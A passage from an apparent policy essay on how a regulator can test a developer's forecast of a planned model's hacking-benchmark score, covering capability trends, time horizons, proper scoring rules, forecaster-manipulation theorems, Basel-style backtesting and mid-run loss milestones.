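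The boundary suits a safety review because it describes what a skilled developer can achieve, whereas an average would include many badly trained models. But Zhang's team tested each curve only within the range of compute it was fitted on, so the results are not evidence that it would hold for a training run above that range.

### Six forecasting methods and their results

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a study with Apollo Research, compared six ways of predicting the scores of leading models. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then predicts the benchmark score directly, or first predicts a measure of general ability and converts that into a score. The measure is either the first factor from Ruan's method or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two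 models' answers.

The team sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
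| Through the first factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the release date, which helps predict capability because later models tend to have both more compute and better training methods. These errors come from few models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts would be a year or more ahead.

Pimpale and colleagues based their real forecasts on release dates and Elo ratings, which are public for almost all leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. They expected models run with simple agent software to score 54% and 55%, respectively. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they expected a score of 0.73, where 1 is expert level.

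The software forecast was fairly good. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best SWE-bench score at about 75% in August 2025. The best score can't have dropped by January, so the 87% forecast was at most about 12 points too high.

The hacking forecast was too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which selected organisations received in April 2026, had essentially reached the maximum score, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). That was eight months before the central forecast and at the start of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored gains from longer reasoning and might underestimate progress.

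### Two measures of the trend

Forecasts based on dates need a measure of ability that remains useful as models improve. Two are now in wide use.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a method from exam design. In its simplest form:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

A program estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together from all available results, so two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same test. The units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Epoch AI reports that since September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Individual scores are less certain than this steady trend suggests. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 is 3.2 points wide,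 equal to nearly three months of progress at the rate for reasoning models.

A regulator could build such an index itself. *Messier* (2026) applied the simple formula to public records of individual test attempts and ranked 74 models without running any new tests. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. The same approach could produce an index for hacking alone.

The other measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours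 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, when METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every seven months. Over the 145 days of the planned run, the leading horizon would grow 2.5-fold at the new rate and 1.6-fold at the old one.

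The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR (2026) said in January that it had timed people completing only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

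Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

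Critics think time horizons exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success with figures from inside two AI companies. The trend implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself says its tasks are tidier than most real jobs. But a reviewer shouldn't cut a hacking forecast by a factor of 33, because breaking into a network has a clearer test of success than most office work.

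The reviewer can most safely use both measures to show how fast models are improving. To turn that rate into a hacking score, the reviewer has to run the hacking test on models whose position on the trend is known.

### What the trend missed in Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In April 2026, it had reached the level expected in November under that trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

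Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. It is less clear how much Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations reported 3.6 times as many serious flaws as in a typical month of 2025, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so extra effort may explain much of the rise. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a program that experts and other AI tools had already examined closely. A reviewer can't assume that a large improvement in one hacking skill means an equal improvement in another.

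The size of the improvement also depended on the kind of test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Some early comparisons also used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, so their results left out most of the jump.

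In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, argues that Claude Mythos fit the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. He adds that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. If he is right, a filing would have helped by disclosing the planned size in advance. A trend based on dates depends on compute continuing to grow at its usual pace, so the reviewer has to check whether the planned run follows that pace.

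### Few generations and saturated tests

One developer usually has too few generations of models to support a reliable trend, though a reviewer might prefer to use only that developer's models because other companies train theirs differently. A line through two models fits them exactly, which leaves no way to estimate its error. With three models, there is only one measurement beyond the two needed to draw a line, so the estimate of how far models fall from it is very uncertain. A 90% interval for the slope must then extend 6.3 standard errors (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) either way, compared with about 1.6 when there are many models.

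One developer's earlier models can be too few to establish a trend, as with Anthropic's. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) presents several redrawn versions of the chart from METR's study of the company. The points fit a steady acceleration, but they also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. These two readings can give different forecasts for the next model. Two of the unreleased models on the chart also appear to be checkpoints of public ones, so they add less evidence than new generations would. A reasonable compromise is to take the starting level from the developer's previous model and the rate of improvement from the whole industry.

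Trends are also hard to measure on a saturated test, where the best models score close to the maximum. Several benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were saturated, and the gap between the two models became clear only on newer, harder benchmarks.

The maximum score may be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym, one of the newer hacking benchmarks, estimates that only 60% to 70% of its tasks are possible, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. If the hypothetical test had the same limit, the 60% threshold would mean solving 92% of the possible tasks. The reviewer should therefore ask how many of the 1,000 tasks a human expert has completed.

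*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gets more use out of an old test by setting aside the tasks that all three of the strongest reference models solve. It estimates ability from the remaining tasks but keeps the difficulty ratings from the full set, so old and new results stay on the same scale. As models improve, fewer tasks remain, so the method only delays the need for a new test.

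### When the filing and the outside estimate disagree

Before comparing the two forecasts, the reviewer has to make sure that they cover the same test, token budget, agent software and number of submissions. The reviewer can then apply this rule:

| Outside estimate | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Inside the filing's interval | Keeps the filing's central forecast, but checks whether its interval is too narrow |
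| Above the interval | Uses the outside estimate unless the developer can show, with measurements, why its model will be weaker |
| Below the interval | Uses the filing's forecast and asks what the developer knows that the trend doesn't show |

The rule favours the higher forecast because the developer has a motive to predict a low score. If the developer's forecast is higher than the one based on the trend, the developer probably has a good reason, such as a new training method. The reviewer shouldn't average the two forecasts, because a developer could then lower the result by filing an unrealistically low number.

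Suppose the reviewer runs the hypothetical hacking test on 20 public models, with 2.5 million tokens per task and one submission, and finds that every 15 points on Epoch AI's index add 1 to the log-odds of success. The planned model is due 18 months after the previous one. Compute for leading training runs has been growing about tenfold in that time, so the index's trend reflects the same growth in compute as the filing. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by 21 points over the 18 months. The log-odds would then rise by 1.4, from −1.39 (a 20% chance of success) to about 0, which gives an outside estimate of 50%.

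The forecast from the trend in earlier models is 2 points above the developer's interval, so the developer has to explain the difference. The trend includes better training methods, while the 40% forecast assumes the new methods make almost no difference. The allowances of 1.3 for undercounted compute and 2 for new methods already raise the filing's forecast to 50%. The reviewer keeps both allowances but doesn't add another for the trend, because that would count the same improvements twice.

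The developer's interval is harder to defend. If the outside estimate has a typical error of 8 points, about the same as the best method in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest, and errors follow a bell curve, its 90% interval runs from 37% to 63%. The chance of reaching the 60% threshold is then about 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 50,000 implied by the filing. The error would probably be larger over 18 months. If the planned model were seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview was, it would score about 64%.

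## Scoring the developer's past forecasts

The developer forecasts 40% and the outside estimate is 50%. The developer's earlier forecasts can help the reviewer decide between them, because a developer whose models keep scoring above its forecasts has probably set this one too low too. But there are few earlier forecasts, and the developer made them knowing that a regulator might read them.

### What the developer tells other people

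A developer benefits from a low forecast when it seeks approval and from a high one when it raises money. The reviewer can use this conflict by asking for everything the developer has told investors, customers and its own board about the planned model. The developer's internal plans are probably the most reliable, because it would lose money if it set prices and hired staff based on a false forecast.

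Suppose the developer predicted in a presentation to investors, given the same month as the filing, that the planned model would solve more than half the tasks in the hacking test. The reviewer first checks whether the two forecasts assume the same conditions. The filing's 40% assumes 2.5 million tokens and one submission per task, and the reviewer has already estimated that a larger budget, newer software and some extra training would raise the result to 52%. If the forecast to investors assumes those more favorable conditions, it is consistent with the filing, and the developer has in effect confirmed the reviewer's estimate. If it assumes the filing's conditions, the two forecasts conflict and the developer has to correct one of them.

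Such claims have recently been fairly accurate, which is a reason not to dismiss the higher figure as salesmanship. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have forecast well.

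### A score that makes honesty pay

Coverage is the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. For 90% intervals it should be about 90%, but a developer can achieve that without forecasting anything, by filing 0% to 100% for nine models and 1% to 2% for the tenth. A useful score also has to depend on the width of the interval. For 90% intervals, one such rule is

score = (u − l) + 20 × m

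where l and u are the ends of the interval and m is the number of points by which the result falls outside it (zero if it falls inside). Lower scores are better. The filing's interval, 32% to 48%, scores 16 if it contains the result. If the planned model gets 50%, the score is 16 + 20 × 2 = 56.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. This rule is proper. Raising the top of the interval by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 if the result lies above the new top. The developer therefore does best to raise the top until it believes the chance of a higher result is 5%, which is where the top of an honest 90% interval belongs. The same argument applies to the bottom.

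The penalty for a dishonest forecast can be large. Suppose the developer privately expects 50%, with the same spread as in its filing. An honest interval, 42% to 58%, would have an expected score of about 20, compared with about 78 for the interval in the filing.

The filing should also give the probability that the model will reach the 60% threshold. A regulator worried about unlikely disasters should score this forecast with the logarithmic rule, which penalizes understating a small probability much more than the common Brier score does. Both rules are proper, meaning that a developer gets its best expected score by filing the probability it believes. Suppose the developer believes the chance is 1 in 10 but files 1 in 50,000. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the model reaches the threshold, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.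 The expected score is 0.09 for the honest forecast and 0.10 for the false one. The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the developer gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and the expected score is 0.33 for the honest forecast and 1.08 for the false one.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a developer may accept a terrible score in exchange for approval of a training run worth billions, unless the score affects later decisions. The theory behind these rules also assumes that neither the forecaster nor the recipient can influence the event, but in AI both can. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper.

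The developer can make a low forecast come true by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that affect their own outcomes in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They showed that for yes-or-no questions, if the effect is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the forecast with the best expected score as close as desired to one that the forecaster still believes after making it. They proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. Whether the model will reach the threshold is a yes-or-no question, which is a reason to ask for that probability as well as an interval, but a simpler precaution is to have the regulator's own testers measure the result.

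If the regulator refuses a run, the forecast for that run can't be scored, so the record will contain mostly forecasts that were low enough to win approval. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a 2011 proof that a decision-maker can still get accurate forecasts for every option by choosing among all the options at random. A regulator that did this would occasionally have to approve a run it believed to be dangerous. It can instead require forecasts for models that the developer will train whatever the regulator decides, such as the larger trial models in the developer's ladder.

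### How little five results prove

Suppose the developer has registered five earlier forecasts, each for a different model. Only the last of these used the current hacking test.

| Model | Forecast | 90% interval | Result | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 8% to 16% | 14% | 8 |
| Second | 30% | 24% to 36% | 33% | 12 |
| Third | 45% | 38% to 52% | 51% | 14 |
| Fourth | 25% | 19% to 31% | 34% | 72 |
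| Fifth (the previous model) | 17% | 12% to 22% | 20% | 10 |

Four of the five results fell inside their intervals. If the intervals are sound and the cases are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five results will fall outside its interval, so this miss doesn't show that the intervals are unsound.

A perfect record would prove little more. If the developer's 90% intervals are sound, all five results will fall inside them 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the developer is overconfident and its intervals really contain only 70% of results, this will still happen 17% of the time. A reviewer who initially thought these two cases equally likely would be 78% sure after five successes that the intervals were sound. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, the developer would need 29 independent forecasts without a miss, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. With one miss,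 it would need 46. At one large model every 18 months, 29 forecasts would take more than 43 years.

A short record can still be strong evidence against a developer. Sound intervals miss two or more outcomes in five about 8% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time.

The reviewer can also check which side of the central forecast the five results fell on. All five were above it. If the developer's forecasts were as likely to be too high as too low, this would happen in one of every 32 such records. The interval score reflects this bias, although coverage does not. Moving every interval up by three points would have put all five results inside their intervals and cut the average score from 23 to 11.

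To estimate the bias, the reviewer converts the forecasts and results to log-odds, because an error of three points means much more at 12% than at 45%. The results were 0.24 higher than the forecasts on average, and the same correction would raise the present forecast from 40% to 46%. The reviewer has already allowed for new methods and later training, which may well have caused the earlier errors too, so the reviewer shouldn't simply add this correction to those allowances.

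A developer might try to lengthen its record by counting every benchmark separately. If it forecast 20 scores for one model and all 20 fell inside their intervals, that looks like most of the 29 successes it needs. But the scores depend on the same training run. If the loss comes out lower than expected, or a new method works unusually well, nearly all the scores will rise together. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases *n* related ones are worth, at least for measuring an average error:

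effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the forecast errors for any two benchmarks in one training run have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 benchmarks provide as much evidence as 1.9 independent cases, and a thousand would provide less than two. Forecasts for separate training runs are better evidence, especially if the runs used different recipes. The record must also include every forecast the developer registered.

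### Passing a test without knowing anything

Even a very long record may not show whether a forecaster knows the subject. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration. When a weather forecaster says there is a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass, but Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass too.

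Pomatto's lecture slides, *Calibration and Approachability*, give a simple method for passing a rough version of the test. The forecaster announces only 25% or 75%, and passes if it rains on no more than half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. Each morning the forecaster checks how far the record falls short of each requirement, giving more weight to the announcement made more often. If the 75% days meet their requirement, the forecaster says 75%. If they don't but the 25% days do, the forecaster says 25%. If both fall short, the forecaster chooses at random, and is less likely to choose the announcement with the larger shortfall. In the long run both shortfalls shrink to zero, whatever the weather. Using finer steps than 25% and 75% can make the forecasts look as precise as anyone likes. The random choice is essential because any method without one would fail on some sequence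 of weather.

A different test won't necessarily help. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can pass it almost as reliably as a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. This holds for any test that reaches a verdict after a finite number of events and almost always passes the informed forecaster, whatever the true probabilities are. Using many tests together isn't a complete answer either. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a list of calibration tests, even an infinite one, can pass them all at once.

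*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example close to a regulator's position. The tester has its own forecast and passes anyone who gave what actually happened a higher probability than the tester did. Suppose the forecasts cover ten yes-or-no questions, which have 1,024 possible sets of answers. The ignorant forecaster copies the tester's forecast, picks one set of answers at random, declares it impossible and spreads its probability over the others. Every other set now has a slightly higher probability than the tester gave it, so the forecaster fails only if the excluded set comes true, a chance of less than 1 in 1,000.

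These theorems depend on assumptions that a regulator doesn't have to accept.

| Assumption | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|
| The forecaster may submit any forecast at all | Accept only forecasts that follow from a stated method, such as a scaling law fitted to the ladder |
| The test must be fair to every expert, however surprising the truth | Accept a small risk of failing a good forecaster in circumstances that seemed very unlikely |
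| The forecaster may choose forecasts at random | Require the data and software, and repeat the calculation |
| The tester judges one forecaster alone | Collect rival forecasts |

Pomatto proves that testing can work if the tester restricts the permitted forecasts in the right way. The best test then compares the forecaster with an imaginary one who starts with no strong preference among the permitted theories. The economist Colin Stewart shows that a tester with prior beliefs can usually tell experts from charlatans if it accepts the small risk in the second row. In Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues' *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (2012), the expert has to name a date by which it will be able to make a sharp prediction. That test also works only if the tester limits which theories the expert may hold.

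A developer knows a great deal about its models, so a reviewer has more reason to worry about slanted forecasts than ignorant ones. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) analyses a forecaster who wants to influence a decision but has to stay calibrated. Suppose a developer plans ten runs. It knows that six have no chance of crossing the capability threshold and that each of the other four has a 25% chance. The regulator approves any run with a stated chance of 10% or less, so it would reject four runs if the developer reported honestly. If the developer instead states a 10% chance for every run, the regulator approves all ten. On average, one of the ten models crosses the threshold, as forecast, so the developer is perfectly calibrated.

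A proper scoring rule penalises slanted forecasts. The slanted forecasts here had an expected Brier score of 0.09, which is worse than the 0.075 expected from honest ones. But the reviewer sees only the slanted forecasts' score and cannot tell that a better one was possible unless somebody else has also made forecasts.

### Comparing rival forecasters

*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that comparing two experts can succeed where testing one fails. The tester starts with even odds on which expert is better informed. After each outcome, the tester multiplies the odds by the probability the first expert gave that outcome, divided by the probability the second gave it. Suppose the first expert gives each of ten events an 80% chance, the second gives each 50%, and eight of them happen. The odds are then 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 7 to 1 in favour of the first expert.

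The guarantee holds only if one of the experts knows the true probabilities. In that case, either the test finds the informed expert or the other expert's forecasts are close to the informed expert's (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017, *On comparison of expert*). A regulator would be content with either result. If nobody knows the true probabilities, the test still produces a winner, whose forecasts may be badly wrong.

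Kavaler and Smorodinsky also prove that a test which never picks the wrong expert must sometimes decline to pick one. They describe an alternative, Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks each expert separately for every combination of forecasts. For example, the reviewer could collect all the cases in which the developer said 10% and a rival said 30%, and see how often the event happened. The developer's trick with the ten runs would fail here if the rival could tell the safe runs from the risky ones. A reviewer would also want to check the comparison after every new model. Ordinary statistical tests become unreliable when checked repeatedly, but *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* provides intervals that remain valid however often the reviewer looks.

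Rival forecasts could come from other companies, independent experts or the regulator's own staff, using published trends in earlier models as a baseline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one existing source, a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI progress. About half the variation in their forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from disagreement between experts. That disagreement is useful because a comparison can't show who forecasts better if everyone makes the same forecast.

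The EU has the beginnings of a system for companies, since its Code of Practice lets them use joint forecasts. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where companies that signed the Code meet the EU's AI Office, discussed a joint forecasting exercise. There has been little public sign of progress since. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), an account of the 17 July meeting, covers the monitoring of released models, companies that might take more risk because competitors do, and copyright, but doesn't mention the forecasts.

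If the exercise goes ahead, each company should submit its own forecast in confidence before seeing the others, and the AI Office should keep the individual figures. A single agreed forecast would be of little use for comparison, and the companies would all benefit from one that led regulators to expect slow progress. The AI Office could also score each forecaster relative to a rival, so that one's gain is the other's loss. *Joint Scoring Rules* finds that this kind of competition removes the incentive to influence the outcome.

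### Which way past forecasts have missed

Comparison has a practical weakness in AI because most forecasters have recently made the same mistake of underestimating progress. Todd found that superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of the forecasts Todd checked.

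| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

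Todd's forecasts for both benchmarks were higher than most people's, so a comparison test would have ranked Todd above nearly all the rivals. But a regulator that relied on the winner would have expected only about a third of the FrontierMath score that models reached.

The forecasts for mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (a famous set of unsolved questions) was about 2054. The median expert on Murphy's panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

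Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although under steady progress it represents about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. The second mistake is easy to make when the small trial models in a filing score close to zero.

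This evidence doesn't prove that the next forecast will be too low. The faster trend raised most of these figures together, so they amount to far fewer independent cases than they seem to. Todd's own revenue prediction, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers of a 2025 survey report that its combined forecast was about right on benchmark scores, though too low on revenue. Still, a developer seeking approval has an incentive to forecast low, which many of the people who guessed low did not. When all five of the hypothetical developer's results turn out higher than it forecast, the reviewer shouldn't attribute that to bad luck.

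### How bank supervisors treat misses

Bank regulators have long dealt with companies that forecast their own risks. A bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses, so it saves money if the model underestimates the risk. Since 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, has used backtests to counter this incentive.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, each day a bank states a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the days in the past year when the actual loss was larger. That count determines a multiplier, which raises the bank's capital requirement.

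| Zone | Exceptions in 250 trading days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The zones account for two possible mistakes, punishing a good model and trusting a bad one. If the exceptions are independent, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ten or more. The supervisor can therefore treat ten exceptions as near-proof of a problem. The evidence in the amber zone is ambiguous, and *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, from the rulebook of the Saudi central bank (SAMA), encourages banks to present more information about their models before the supervisor acts. A bank with a poor model can still land in the green zone. If it exceeds its stated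 loss on 2% of days, twice as often as it should, it has a 44% chance of doing so. Even a bank with no exceptions has a multiplier of 1.50.

An AI regulator can't copy the numbers used for banks, because a bank produces 250 results a year and the hypothetical developer has produced only five in total. The regulator could instead count only results above the top of the interval, which are the ones that matter for safety. A developer with sound intervals has a 23% chance of at least one such result in five, and a 2% chance of two or more. One would put the developer in the amber zone, and two or more would put it in the red. Being in the green zone would be very weak evidence that a developer's intervals are sound, since a developer whose models exceed the top of the interval a fifth of the time would still have a one in three chance of no such results in five.

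Several of the smaller Basel rules transfer better. If a bank can't produce a day's figures, the day counts as an exception, so a result the developer fails to report should count as a miss. The bank also has to document and explain every exception. Supervisors count exceptions by comparing the stated loss with the actual loss, and again by comparing it with the loss the bank would have made if it had kept the previous day's investments. They use the higher count, so that the bank can't blame its trades for a bad model's exceptions or rely on lucky trades to hide them.

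The reviewer can do the same with the hypothetical developer's fourth model, which scored 34%, above the interval's top of 31%. Suppose the developer explains that it used 30% more compute than planned. On the developer's usual curve, the extra compute would have raised the forecast from 25% to about 27% and the top of the interval to about 33%, so the result is still a miss. The developer is in the amber zone with most of the error unexplained, so the reviewer can require a larger safety margin.

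A penalty of this kind also gives developers some reason not to forecast too low, because a low forecast now makes the next approval harder to get. It won't deter a company that cares much more about the present run than about any later one. Basel has a stronger remedy for the worst records. If one of a bank's trading desks has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank must stop using its own model for that desk and apply a standard formula set by the regulator. A developer in the red zone could similarly lose the right to rely on its own forecast. In the hypothetical case, the reviewer would then discard the developer's 40% and start from the outside estimate of 50%.

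## Testing the forecast while the run is under way

Five past results aren't enough to show whether the developer's forecast of 40% is too low, but the training run produces new evidence every day. To use that evidence, the reviewer has to know beforehand what the developer expects at each stage. The EU's Code of Practice already has developers run quick evaluations at trigger points they choose. If the developer also registers an expected result and a tolerance for each evaluation, the evaluations will test the forecast.

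### Registering the milestones

Besides its Delphi forecast, Marin registered one before training a model with 129 billion parameters. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that the team expected a final loss of 2.252 and that the finished model did better, with a lower loss. A safety reviewer would count this as an error on the dangerous side, because the model may also be more capable than forecast.

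It is too late to change the plan by the end of a run, so the hypothetical developer also registers forecasts for four earlier points. It defines these points by compute used, because breakdowns can change the dates.

| Share of planned compute | Expected loss | Expected score | Score with twice the planned effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.882 | 16% | 20% |
| 25% | 1.871 | 22% | 27% |
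| 50% | 1.864 | 27% | 34% |
| 75% | 1.861 | 31% | 38% |

The table's expected losses come from the scaling law in the filing, with the model's size fixed and the number of tokens growing. Its expected scores follow the developer's curve, lowered because a checkpoint gets only a short course of post-training before the test. For example, if the previous model scores 16% after the same short course, instead of the 20% it scored after the full one, the table lowers every expected score by the difference between those two scores in log-odds.

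The expected loss hardly changes after the first milestone. It is 1.864 at the halfway point and 1.859 at the end of the run. If the measured loss were already 1.859 at the halfway point, the model would be performing as if it had used twice the compute. The reviewer needs a very accurate measurement to detect this, because the difference is only 0.005.

### Correcting for the learning rate

A checkpoint's loss can't be compared directly with the losses in the table, because the scaling law describes finished runs. Developers raise and lower the learning rate during a run according to a plan called the learning-rate schedule. In the 25-trillion-token run described in Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers raised the rate over the first 200 billion tokens, held it constant until 20 trillion, and lowered it to a hundredth of its peak over the last 5 trillion. While the rate is high,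 each adjustment to the parameters overshoots a little, so they keep bouncing around a good setting. Lowering the rate lets them settle, and the loss drops quickly.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measured this drop in models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token. Lowering the learning rate at the end cut the final loss by a constant 2.45%. If the same figure applied to the hypothetical run, the halfway checkpoint would have a loss of about 1.91. That is worse than the previous model's 1.879, so a reviewer who compared the two without adjusting for the drop would conclude that the new model was less capable.

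Some formulas correct for the schedule. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, use this one:

loss = L₀ + A × S₁^(−α) − C × S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at every step so far, which is roughly how far the parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen, counting recent cuts less because they take time to have their full effect. The developer fits the other four numbers to one or two loss curves. The researchers fitted them to two runs of 20,000 steps, then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs with other schedules. The average error was 0.2%. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) describes another formula that needs fewer than three curves. A reviewer can check such a formula against the log so far, then enter the rest of the schedule to predict the final loss.

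At a loss of 1.86, an error of 0.2% amounts to 0.004, nearly as much as the 0.005 that separates a run on plan from one with twice the effective compute. Other published errors are larger. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reduced the error on held-out runs from 0.024 to 0.013 by adjusting its measure of the learning rate. Li and Liu report that the Delphi team's own forecasts for seven larger runs missed by 0.018 on average. (Those models were much smaller than the planned one, and their losses change faster with compute, so a given error matters less.)

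The reviewer can learn more by comparing the run with earlier models at the same stage, under the same schedule and on the same held-out text. Errors that affect all the runs equally then cancel out.

### When loss curves share one shape

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the loss curves of models of different sizes can coincide almost exactly, as the K2 Team's later did. They plotted each curve against the share of training completed and rescaled it:

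rescaled loss = (current loss − L₀) / (final loss − L₀)

L₀ is the irreducible loss. The researchers call the result "collapse" because many curves fall onto one. They trained models with 10 million to 80 million parameters on chess games and computer-generated images. When the learning rate fell to zero, the rescaled curves differed from one another less than repeated runs of a single model did, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

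The scaling law implies collapse when the learning rate is constant. If the developer balances model size and the amount of training text well, the two terms of the reducible loss shrink in about the same proportion as models grow, so the loss curve keeps its shape. Under the filing's law, the reducible loss halfway through training should be about 12% above its final value for both the previous model and the planned one.

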